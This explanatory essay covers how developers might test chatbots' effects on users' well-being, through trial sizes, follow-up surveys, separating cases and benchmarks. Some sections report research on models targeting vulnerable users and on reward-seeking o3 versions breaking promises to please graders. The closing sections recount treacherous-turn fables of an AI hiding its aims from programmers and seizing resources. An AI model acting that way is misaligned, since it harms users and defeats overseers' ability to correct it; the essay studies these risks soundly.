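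According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the results in the company's system cards come from offline tests unless otherwise noted. An offline test runs the model on stored messages, so it can't detect what happens in a person's life afterwards, including whether they are better off.

The company also had commercial reasons to favor a chatbot that people return to. According to The Decoder, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025, and the company wanted 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Lambert had written in May that user retention was not remotely a concern for the people who train models' behavior at AI companies. Both accounts may be right, since the people who train a model don't necessarily decide when to release it.

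### How many people a test needs

A company can also dismiss a worrying result by judging the study too small. In a four-week trial with 981 participants, reported by Fang, Liu and colleagues, OpenAI and MIT researchers found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not adopt the idea until months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

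A short calculation shows how large a trial has to be. Suppose a developer gives a new version to *n* randomly chosen people, leaves another *n* on the old version, and compares their average scores. The difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*), measured in SD. By convention, researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no effect. This requires the effect, *d*, to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

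*d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 15.7/*d*²

To detect an effect of 0.1 SD, a test needs about 1,570 people in each group. To detect 0.05 SD, it needs about 6,300. If the developer also surveys everyone beforehand, and the earlier scores correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, adjusting for them multiplies these numbers by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. Each group then needs about 800 people for the larger effect and 3,200 for the smaller one.

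By this formula, a trial that split 981 people evenly between two versions could reliably detect an effect of about 0.18 SD, but it could easily miss a smaller one. The finding about heavy users had a more serious weakness than sample size, because participants chose how much they used ChatGPT. The surveys of AI companion users have the same problem.

Even an effect as small as 0.05 SD could matter a great deal across a whole user base. Unemployment lowers evaluative scores by about 0.43 SD, so a drop of 0.05 SD would lower the average score about as much as if one user in nine had become unemployed.

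For a large developer, finding enough people is easy. Two groups of 6,300 are about one in 40,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. If only a tenth of those invited agreed to take part, and half of those finished, the developer would have to invite about 250,000 people, or one user in 2,000.

Running a trial for long enough is harder. Suppose a new version lowers people's sense of purpose at a steady rate, by 0.1 SD over six months. The table shows how many people a trial needs to detect the decline if it stops before six months.

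| Length of trial | Effect so far (SD) | People per group | With adjustment for earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.008 | 265,000 | 135,000 |
| 6 weeks | 0.023 | 29,500 | 15,000 |
| 13 weeks | 0.05 | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| 26 weeks | 0.1 | 1,570 | 800 |

A trial half as long needs four times as many people. A company with hundreds of millions of users could in principle detect even the two-week effect, but only if the harm begins at once. If people's sense of purpose starts to fall only in the third month, perhaps because friendships take that long to lapse, a two-week trial can't detect the decline, however many people take part.

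Very small effects are also easy to confuse with bias. Suppose the new version leads an extra 1 percent of its group to skip the final survey, and these people are 1 SD less happy than average. The average score of those who answer then rises by about 0.01 SD, which is more than enough to hide the two-week effect, no matter how many people take part.

Waiting six months is awkward for a company that updates its chatbot every two or three months, because by then it would have replaced the version it was testing. It could leave a small random group on the old version after a release and keep comparing them with users on the new one. The results would come too late for that release but could inform the next one.

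### Harm to a small group of users

The calculation so far assumes that all users are affected equally. If instead 2 percent of users lose 0.5 SD and the rest lose nothing, the average falls by only 0.01 SD, and detecting that takes 157,000 people per group. If the developer knows which users are at risk and compares them separately, it needs only 63 of them per group. Recruiting about 3,150 people per group at random would include that many, so the trial could be about fifty times smaller.

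Training on users' feedback could produce harm of this kind. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. Most of them rewarded sound advice, but some, whose profiles suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to go ahead. Even when only 2 percent of users were in the second group, the model learned to encourage them and to behave appropriately with everyone else. It could score higher this way than by treating everyone alike. The model did no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before the training.

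This was an early experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, and no real person took part. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small share of real users would reward harmful answers, which is plausible. The experiment shows that a company could have a good average and good scores on general tests while its chatbot repeatedly harmed the same few people. It doesn't establish that any company's chatbot has learned to do this.

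Later figures from OpenAI suggest how small the groups at risk may be. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports more than 800 million weekly users, so each 0.15 percent is over a million people. But a test group of 10,000 would contain only about 15 people with heightened attachment and 7 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

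Counting such cases automatically is also difficult, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose a program catches 99 percent of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. About 14 of every 15 flags would then be false alarms. If a new version of the chatbot made real cases 50 percent more common, the share of users flagged would rise only from 1.07 to 1.10 percent, which a company might well attribute to random variation.

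Developers can't learn much about these rare cases from users' preferences either. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize dangers that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. This suggests that a company can add such a safeguard without making its chatbot much less popular, but also that an ordinary A/B test would show little change if the company removed it.

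The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reports like these are essential for learning what can go wrong, but they have no comparison group, and some of these people might have had a crisis anyway. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that it is still largely unclear how chatbots affect users' beliefs and mental health at scale.

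Developers could recruit more people from groups that may be at risk, such as heavy users and people who are already lonely or depressed. They could then compare both the average results and the number of people in each group who got much worse. Ruan and colleagues propose a rule for acting on such results: a company should ordinarily expand an AI system only if, among other things, no important aspect of well-being falls below an agreed threshold and no substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. Under this rule, gains for most users could not cancel out serious harm to a few.

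The rule would be hard to apply to small differences. A company that checked six aspects of well-being in five groups would run 30 comparisons. If these were independent and the new version had no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level would be 79 percent. Real answers are correlated, so the actual chance would be somewhat lower. The company could demand stronger evidence from each comparison, but then it would need more people. It could also repeat the trial whenever it got a worrying result, but that would take more time.

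### Asking users again weeks later

A more ambitious idea is to train the chatbot on how people are doing some time later. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, but that could still mean satisfaction with ChatGPT rather than with life. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and want AI companies to offer at least one mode that aims at long-term well-being, for users who choose it. The company would contact these users days or weeks after a conversation, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction With Life Scale alongside questions about the particular decision. It would use the answers first to evaluate the chatbot and then, "where validated", to train it.

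One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may well be true, but if the chatbot repeats it for weeks, the user may put off looking honestly at the relationship. Rating each answer separately would not reveal this problem, but asking the user a month later whether they regret how things went might.

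Well-being scores are easier to use for evaluation than for training, because evaluation only requires the company to compare averages. For training, it has to work out which of the AI's responses changed the scores. If one style of conversation raises people's scores by 0.05 SD and half of the users get it, the style accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the variation in scores. The rest comes from things like work, health, family and people's mood when they answered.

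Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways around this. The cheapest is to reward features of single answers that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging someone to consider another person's point of view. Developers could also train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from its first part, and use the predictions as a reward. The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations by their later results. The first two options replace the follow-up score with another proxy, which training might exploit as it exploited the reward models in OpenAI's experiments.

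Even a direct follow-up score becomes a proxy once a company trains on it. A chatbot could raise life satisfaction a month later by persuading people to expect less, or reduce regret by never mentioning the options they passed up. Since the surveys are voluntary, it could also raise the average by discouraging unhappy users from answering. The company would still have to choose between satisfaction and purpose, however long it waited to ask.

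The delay helps because flattery and jokes may improve someone's mood for an evening but probably won't affect their questionnaire answers a month later, so training would be less likely to favor them. Training could still favor anything that lastingly changed how people answer, even on a well-tested questionnaire.

Anderson and colleagues also accept that follow-ups are noisy and raise privacy concerns, but reply that companies already optimize for engagement, which can also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. That is a good argument for collecting follow-up data, but a weaker one for training on it. To avoid paternalism, they would have the chatbot explain briefly why it is pushing back, and let users overrule it or leave the mode. Because users could choose whether to use the mode, the results would come from people who wanted a more demanding chatbot, and might not apply to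 those who didn't.

A cautious developer could train on one follow-up measure and keep others out of training. If life satisfaction rose while purpose, friendships or the rate at which people quit jobs they disliked did not improve, the developer would have reason to doubt the life satisfaction score. Using the other measures to choose between versions would also optimize for them to some extent. But choosing among a handful of versions a year optimizes far less than training does, so these measures should remain informative for longer.

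## Test cases on which the measures disagree

A trial on users can take months, but a chatbot answers a question in seconds. Developers could therefore use separating cases, in which mood, life satisfaction and purpose call for different advice, to spot a problem before the chatbot has affected anyone's life.

### Several goals can fit the same training

If two goals lead to the same action in every situation a system encounters during training, nobody can tell from its training behavior which one it has learned. Its behavior in other situations depends on which goal was easier to learn, on details of the training method, and sometimes on luck.

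Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles well but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. So a system trained on even a perfect measure of purpose might not pursue purpose.

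The agent might have learned to run to the right, or it might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level. Moving the coin couldn't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the agent will run past the coin. The researchers therefore made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

Another of their games more closely resembles the problem with well-being. Agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, keys were twice as common as chests, but the agents still went out of their way to collect every key. People with a sense of purpose usually have goals, so a chatbot trained to give people purpose could make a similar mistake by loading them with goals.

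Later work suggests that developers may not even have the right candidates in mind for what an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, apparently because it had learned color and not shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and traced much of this behavior to the way agents receive images, as separate red, green and blue channels. Many agents had learned to detect the line mainly through one channel. Offered a green line and a yellow gem, some agents preferred the line and others the gem, although their training differed only in its random starting point. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one competently sought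 out a white gem over a yellow line.

A chatbot might likewise follow some feature of conversations that nobody has named, rather than mood or purpose. A good test result for one model also may not hold for the next, even if the developer trains both in exactly the same way.

The same ambiguity arises when training language models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they like affordable things, American things, or just those cheeses. Before this training, one model had been trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for America. The first model then favored cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while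 the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

So developers may be able to settle what their examples leave open by explaining the reasons behind those examples. They would still have to check that the explanation worked. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results with a related method, whose effects tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason.

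Developers can also include separating cases in training. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. Encouragingly, this suggests that a few well-chosen cases can help a lot. But the researchers knew that the coin was the right answer, whereas a company that trained on separating cases about well-being would have to decide what the right answers were.

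### Three ordinary cases

The cases below are invented, though the second draws on the research about income. Each includes facts about what would happen, since two advisers with the same target might otherwise disagree only because they expected different consequences.

A nurse on a children's cancer ward can move to a skin clinic for the same pay. She tried the clinic for two months. Her days were more pleasant and she slept better, but she felt she was no longer doing anything important, and she rated her life a 7 instead of her usual 8.

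An engineer can become a regional manager at twice his current salary. He has wanted a position like this since college and would be more satisfied with his life if he got it. He knows from a stint as acting manager that he would spend his days in tense meetings and give up the design work he is best at, which he finds more worthwhile than managing.

A retired bookkeeper enjoys her days and rates her life a 9. Her town has asked her to rescue its failing library, which would take two years. She would learn a lot, and many people would depend on her. She would also often be tired and worried, and judging by a similar project, her rating would fall to 8.

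| Decision | Hedonic adviser | Evaluative adviser | Eudaimonic adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the ward for the clinic? | Yes | No | No |
| Become a regional manager? | No | Yes | No |
| Take on the library? | No | No | Yes |

Any two of these advisers disagree about two of the three decisions, so the decisions together can distinguish all three advisers. A single decision isn't enough, since advice to stay on the ward, for example, rules out the hedonic adviser but fits both of the others.

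Real systems don't answer so consistently. Suppose a system that follows mood would advise people like the nurse to leave for the clinic 80 percent of the time, and one that follows purpose would do so 20 percent of the time. Each recommendation to leave multiplies the odds in favor of mood by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each recommendation to stay divides them by 4. If the system recommends leaving in seven of ten independent cases, the odds in favor of mood rise by a factor of 4⁷⁻³, or 256. On an ordinary question, where both systems have the same 95 percent chance of giving a particular answer, the factor is 1, so asking more such questions wouldn't help distinguish them. The calculation compares only two explanations, and a third could be correct.

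A third possible explanation is sycophancy. A system trained on thumbs-up clicks may recommend whatever the nurse already seems to want. The developer can test for this by writing two versions of each case that differ only in whether the nurse leans toward the clinic or the ward.

### The experience machine and other extremes

Philosophers used separating cases long before AI developers did. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, and concluded that things matter to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

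A hedonic adviser would recommend the machine, and so would the other two if they relied on questionnaires filled in inside the tank. The would-be novelist would report having the best possible life and doing very worthwhile things. An adviser would object only if it considered whether the novel or the friend was real. The machine therefore helps separate what people report from how their lives are actually going, but does little to separate the three kinds of questionnaire. An evaluative adviser could also reach a different answer by asking people to rate life in the tank before they got in.

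People's refusals to enter an experience machine are weaker evidence against hedonism than they seem. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had always lived in such a machine, and to choose whether to leave. When they were told nothing about their real lives, 46 percent stayed. When they were told they were really maximum-security prisoners, 87 percent stayed, and when they were told they were really rich artists in Monaco, half did. Someone who refused the machine because only reality matters should leave in all three cases. Part of the reluctance to switch is probably status quo bias, a preference for the life one already has. Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove this bias, partly by asking people about a stranger instead of themselves, and opinion was fairly evenly split. Still, about half of De Brigard's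 students would have given up a familiar life for an unknown real one, which is hard to explain if only feelings matter to them.

An AI system may have picked up the same bias from human writing. A developer could check by reversing the nurse's case, so that she works at the clinic and is thinking of moving to the ward, and keeping the facts about both jobs the same. If the system advises her to stay in her current job in both versions, it isn't following any of the three measures.

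Another classic case is the happily deceived spouse. Suppose a woman who adores her husband and rates her life a 9 asks a chatbot to sort the household bills, which show that he is paying for another woman's apartment. A hedonic adviser would sort the bills and say nothing. An evaluative adviser would also say nothing if it went by her current rating, but would tell her if it went by the rating she would give if she knew the facts. A eudaimonic adviser would probably tell her, since her marriage isn't the caring relationship she thinks it is. But a chatbot might also tell her because it follows a rule about honesty, so telling her is only weak evidence that it gives weight to how well she is functioning.

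The economist Amartya Sen worried about people who are contented because hardship has taught them to want little. One example would be a man whose family stopped him from going to college. Thirty years later he is cheerful, rates his life an 8 and says studying isn't for people like him. He asks a chatbot for something to do in the evenings, and the local college offers free courses. The eudaimonic adviser would mention the courses, but the hedonic and evaluative advisers would suggest a film club because hearing about the courses might stir up regret.

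A fair test would pair him with someone for whom wanting less is wise, such as a former climber who can no longer walk and has stopped thinking about mountains. All three advisers might decide not to try to change the climber's outlook. A system that urged both people to aim higher might seem to promote eudaimonic well-being in his case, but it would just be unkind to the climber.

### Which target the developers have in mind

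The nurse's case has a right answer only if the developer has chosen a target. Many companies would say they want to give users what users want, but people sometimes choose against their own predicted well-being. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones studied this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). In one scenario, respondents compared an $80,000 job that allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night with a $140,000 job that allows six. They said which job they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or, in some versions of the survey, more satisfied with their lives.

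The two answers matched 83 percent of the time. The mismatches were partly systematic. People's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices, even after the researchers accounted for predicted well-being. The choices were hypothetical, and some of the mismatches may have been mistakes. But a parent who knowingly gives up some happiness for the family hasn't made a mistake, and a system that maximized the parent's happiness would override a considered choice.

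Choices can also be a poor guide to what people need. *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated world in which a person wanders around looking for ways to meet needs such as safety and belonging. In one version of the world, the most attractive places also meet those needs best. The other version adds places that are unusually attractive but satisfy the need for belonging slowly, much like an app designed to hold people's attention. Lehman hypothesized that engagement and flourishing would go together in the first version and diverge in the second. A developer who had tested only in the first would have no reason to distinguish engagement from flourishing.

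Companies' own statements are more helpful than "what users want", but they don't settle the nurse's case either. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's chatbot to give appropriate weight to users' "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. "Flourishing" could cover all three kinds of measure, although it sounds eudaimonic. The emphasis on autonomy might lead Claude to help the nurse think and leave the decision to her. The document acknowledges that it is likely to be unclear, underspecified or even contradictory in places.

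OpenAI similarly leaves open how much happiness a user should give up for purpose, though its commitments rule out some bad targets. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company aims to benefit users, not to maximize revenue or time on its site that does them no good. In 2025 OpenAI also made explicit in the Model Spec that its models should support and respect users' real-world relationships.

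This kind of vagueness seems to affect how models behave. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 separating cases, each a request that forced a choice between two values, and put them to twelve models from four companies. In more than 70,000 cases, some models favored a value that others opposed. For some values, the models' responses differed by company, but for "personal growth and wellbeing" there was no clear pattern by company, and the researchers suggest that developers should give more specific guidance on it. Three AI judges also agreed only moderately on whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The set of values came from conversations with Claude, and Claude models did most of the scoring, so different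 values or judges might have produced somewhat different results.

Until a developer has settled on a target, a separating case can show that two versions of a chatbot differ, but not that either is wrong. If one version sends 70 percent of such nurses to the clinic and the next sends 30 percent, the change could affect many careers, yet the developer would have no grounds to call either version faulty. It might decide afterwards that it had wanted whatever the chatbot did. The simplest protection is to write down the right answers, or the acceptable range, before running the test.

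In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point out that the right theory of well-being can depend on context. Relief from distress may be the right aim for someone in pain, and growth the right aim for a student. A developer who accepts this needs test cases on which the measures disagree for each context, because a system that correctly puts comfort first for someone in pain could wrongly do the same for a student.

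### Changing what a model has learned about its graders

A model might also learn to pursue whatever its graders reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. It is hard to find cases that distinguish this from pursuing what developers want, because graders mostly reward what developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided this problem by changing what models had learned about graders and developers.

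The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented articles and memos in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while its leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on similar documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any model behaved. Both copies then worked on coding tasks in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that they needed to finish the task.

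Let *R* be the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise. The influence of the grader is:

gap = *R*(grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty) − *R*(grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion)

In the full paper by Højmark and colleagues, the gap was 16 percentage points (40 − 24) for an early version of o3 and 78 points (87 − 9) for a late version. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. On neutral matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the later versions also followed the grader's preference over that of users or leadership more often. Their choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little.

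The documents had to give the two parties conflicting wishes, because when they described only one party's wishes, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please one party. It identified the right party in most tests, though a model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

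The result comes from one training run on mostly short coding tasks, and the model had not yet gone through the safety training that might have reduced the effect. It doesn't establish that chatbots on the market behave this way when people ask them about their lives. A chatbot that did would have no fixed view about mood and purpose. It could advise every nurse in a test to stay on the ward because graders seemed to reward that advice, and advise differently when they seemed to reward something else.

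A developer could look for this with the same method. One copy of a chatbot would learn that graders reward a good mood at the end of a conversation while the developers want users to have purpose, and the other copy would learn the reverse. If both copies gave the nurse the advice that graders reward, the developer would know that the chatbot's good advice depended on good grading. In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a member of the team said the method could probably measure sycophancy too, but they had not explored such uses much.

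### A benchmark with 809 metrics

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, attempts to test chatbots for their effects on people. It combines 26 earlier benchmarks into 809 metrics, each a specific behavior that counts as good or bad for users. For every metric, an AI model writes six scenarios, three with a teenage user and three with an adult. A second model plays the user over a whole conversation and puts pressure on the chatbot, and a third judges whether the behavior occurred. Ten chatbots went through a total of 48,540 conversations.

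Whole conversations are a better test than single questions. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a chatbot that gave a user a balanced framework for deciding about a job offer, a reply that would have looked fine on its own. When the user pressed for a definite answer, the chatbot told them to turn the job down.

The benchmark also scores different kinds of benefit separately. The chatbots showed 79.1 percent of the desirable behaviors for mental and emotional health, 56.0 percent of those for agency and purpose, and 45.9 percent of those for learning and skills. They may be better at comforting people than at helping them grow, as one would expect from systems trained on users' approval. However, the metrics may be harder to pass in some areas than in others.

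ImpactBench is less useful for showing which target a chatbot follows, because it mostly tests whether a behavior is present, not which of two benefits the chatbot puts first. A chatbot could comfort people in one scenario and encourage their growth in another without ever having to choose between the two. In the job conversation, a firm recommendation counts as a failure whichever option it favors. That reflects a defensible view of autonomy, but it means that the benchmark's scoring already depends on a view of what is good for users.

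The scores also depend on the AI judge. A panel of outside experts reviewed 18 of the metrics, and their majority view matched the judge's verdict 83.3 percent of the time. But the experts often disagreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 across metrics, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People have to agree on what counts as supporting someone's agency before a judge can get it right, so improving the judge won't solve this.

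Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. In *ChatBench*, a dataset of answers to 396 test questions, the accuracy of AI models alone failed to predict the accuracy of people working with them. Training a simulated user on some of these conversations improved its predictions considerably, so the gap may be reducible. It is probably harder to close for well-being, where the outcome appears months after the conversation. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that its metrics are proxies and that a chatbot that passes a test of supporting agency has not been shown to make anyone more autonomous.

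### Reading a good answer

Suppose a chatbot advises the nurse to stay, whichever way she is leaning, and gives similarly good advice in a hundred other cases. These answers show that it can recognize advice that serves people's sense of purpose. But any capable model has been trained on a great deal of such advice and could just as easily write what a hedonist would say, so the answers are weaker evidence of how it behaves when nobody has asked it to evaluate someone's life choices.

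Most of a chatbot's influence on users probably comes from smaller choices, such as whether to praise a plan, ask one more question or suggest calling a friend. A chatbot that tells the nurse to stay on the ward could still keep her talking past midnight. There is a hint of this in ImpactBench, where chatbots in emotional conversations often encouraged healthy ways of coping but avoided inviting the user to keep talking only 1.7 percent of the time. Separating cases should therefore include these smaller choices. For instance, a user who is enjoying a late conversation might mention an early shift, and the developer could check whether the chatbot brings the conversation to a close.

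A bad answer is often more informative than a good one. If the developers want the chatbot to favor purpose, and it keeps steering people toward pleasanter, emptier jobs even when it has all the facts, they have found a problem with little effort. If it answers well, it may still be giving the answers its graders prefer, imitating good advice that it doesn't act on elsewhere, or pursuing a different target that happens to favor the same answers in these cases.

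Comparing a model with its earlier versions avoids some of this uncertainty, because a habit of imitating good advice should affect both versions. Suppose a developer gives a chatbot 200 separating cases before and after training it on mood scores, and the share of answers that favor purpose falls from 70 to 60 percent. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.7 × 0.3/200 + 0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 4.7 percentage points, so a fall of 10 points would be fairly good evidence that the training shifted the advice toward mood. The test needs no users and could run every day of training. It would detect only changes that appear in those 200 cases. The developer would also have to keep the cases out of the training data, since a model trained on them could learn only the right answers to those cases.

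## The argument that the difference stays hidden until the AI is powerful

Suppose a chatbot does well on every test so far. It gives the nurse good advice, its users feel better after six months, and their sense of purpose holds up. Some AI safety researchers would still worry about a much more capable version. They argue that a weak system may be able to raise its score on a proxy measure only by doing what its developers want, so its good behavior is poor evidence of what it will do once it has other ways to raise that score. Their usual example is an AI built to make people happy.

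### From smiles to heroin

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky presents the argument as a fable in *Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment. Some programmers want an AI that makes people happy, so they train it to produce smiles. At first, it can do this only by performing its tasks well. Later it controls some simple robots and learns that tickling people also makes them smile. The programmers change its goal so that tickling no longer counts.

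The AI then reads Wikipedia and works out that heroin would make people extremely happy, as its goal defines the word. The programmers changed its goal after the tickling, and it knows they would do so again if it gave anyone heroin now, so it behaves as reassuringly as it can and waits. Eventually it turns every galaxy it can reach into tiny computers, which run the simplest thing that matches its definition of happiness and feel nothing.

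Arbital calls this a context disaster, meaning that an AI's good behavior during development doesn't lead to good results once the AI is smarter or has more options. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the fable is extremely oversimplified, but he expects the general pattern. He thinks a context disaster deserves about a 1 on a scale of surprise from 1 to 10.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the kind of solution the AI finds a "perverse instantiation". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines this as a way of achieving a goal as stated that violates what the programmers meant by it. Given the goal "Make us smile", for example, an AI might paralyze people's facial muscles into permanent smiles. Programmers asked how to make people smile think of jokes. They may not foresee a solution like paralysis because they have human biases and filters, as the philosopher John Danaher explains in an article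 for IEET, an institute for technology ethics.

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* argues that the highest-scoring solution will usually be an extreme one. Suppose an AI has an amount *M* of material and each smiling face uses an amount *m*. It can make *M*/*m* faces, so it makes the most faces by shrinking each one as far as possible, down to the size of molecules. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about ignored attributes has the same logic. An AI that uses a fixed budget to maximize the number of people who answer 10 on a life-satisfaction survey would look for the cheapest way to get people to answer 10, which is unlikely to be giving them a good life.

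Giving the AI a more modest goal may not help. Suppose the goal is only for the new father to rate his life at least 8, and the AI is 99.9 percent sure he will. It can still raise the probability to 99.99 percent, perhaps by taking control of more of his life in case something goes wrong.

### The treacherous turn

In the book excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines decades in which driverless trucks and military drones make fewer mistakes as they get smarter. People conclude, with plenty of supporting data, that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment and release it because its behavior keeps improving. Bostrom calls the result the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak but, once it is strong enough, begins without warning to reshape the world according to its own goals.

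In his account, the difference can stay hidden without any deceit. One of his example AIs aims to make its project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money. As it gets smarter, the sponsor gets happier. Then it realizes that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is already powerful enough, it implants them, and it has never hidden anything. If not, it may hide the idea until it is.

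Arbital uses "treacherous turn" only for cases in which the AI hides its intentions, and the term has that narrower meaning from here on. To show the difference in symbols, let T be 0 if nobody ever runs the AI, so a positive T means the AI did more good than harm. The AI always picks the plan with the highest expected P, choosing from a narrow set of plans during development and a wider set later. The table gives the expected T of the plan it picks.

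| | Developers' forecast during development | The AI's own forecast during development | The AI's forecast with more options |
|---|---|---|---|
| New options change the best plan | T > 0 | T > 0 | T < 0 |
| Treacherous turn | T > 0 | T < 0 | T < 0 |

Only the middle column distinguishes the two cases, and developers can't read it off the AI's behavior. An AI that would remain good for people looks the same to them as well. (Arbital has a further category for systems that go wrong simply because they compute harder, for instance by starting to take bizarre theories about the universe seriously.)

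### Two ways to be wrong about happiness

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thinks people often confuse two failures. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), he describes two AIs that behave identically in training. Both tell jokes, buy people flowers and listen to anyone who needs it.

One AI cares about making people happy but has the wrong concept of happiness. Once it is powerful, it locks everyone in separate, heavily defended cells and pumps them full of opiates. The other AI has a mixture of goals, such as getting energy and computer memory, and never cared about happiness. Under the conditions of its training, those goals together happened to lead it to make people happy. With more power, the balance among them shifts, and it spends most of the universe on things that have little to do with anyone's happiness.

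These failures need different remedies. For the AI with the wrong concept, developers would have to make its concept match theirs even in extreme situations. For the AI with the mixture, they would first have to get it to care about one thing. Soares compares the mixture to the result of human evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. People were never trying to maximize their genetic fitness, so they didn't invent condoms because of a mistaken idea of it.

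An AI that pursues pleasant feelings when its developers meant purpose has a wrong concept in Soares's sense. The prisoners might score very well on a hedonic measure, and one commenter on his post thought it mattered whether they were really happy. If the developers were convinced hedonists and the opiates worked, the AI would have given them roughly what they asked for. Most people would be appalled by the cells, which suggests they mean more by happiness than feeling good.

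Test cases like the nurse's are better at revealing that an AI has a wrong concept of happiness than that it has a mixture of goals. An AI that equates happiness with pleasant feelings should recommend the more pleasant job fairly consistently. An AI with a mixture of goals might favor the more pleasant job in one set of cases and the more meaningful one in another, or change its pattern when it gets a new tool. A developer who considered only whether the AI follows mood or purpose would then become confident in a wrong answer.

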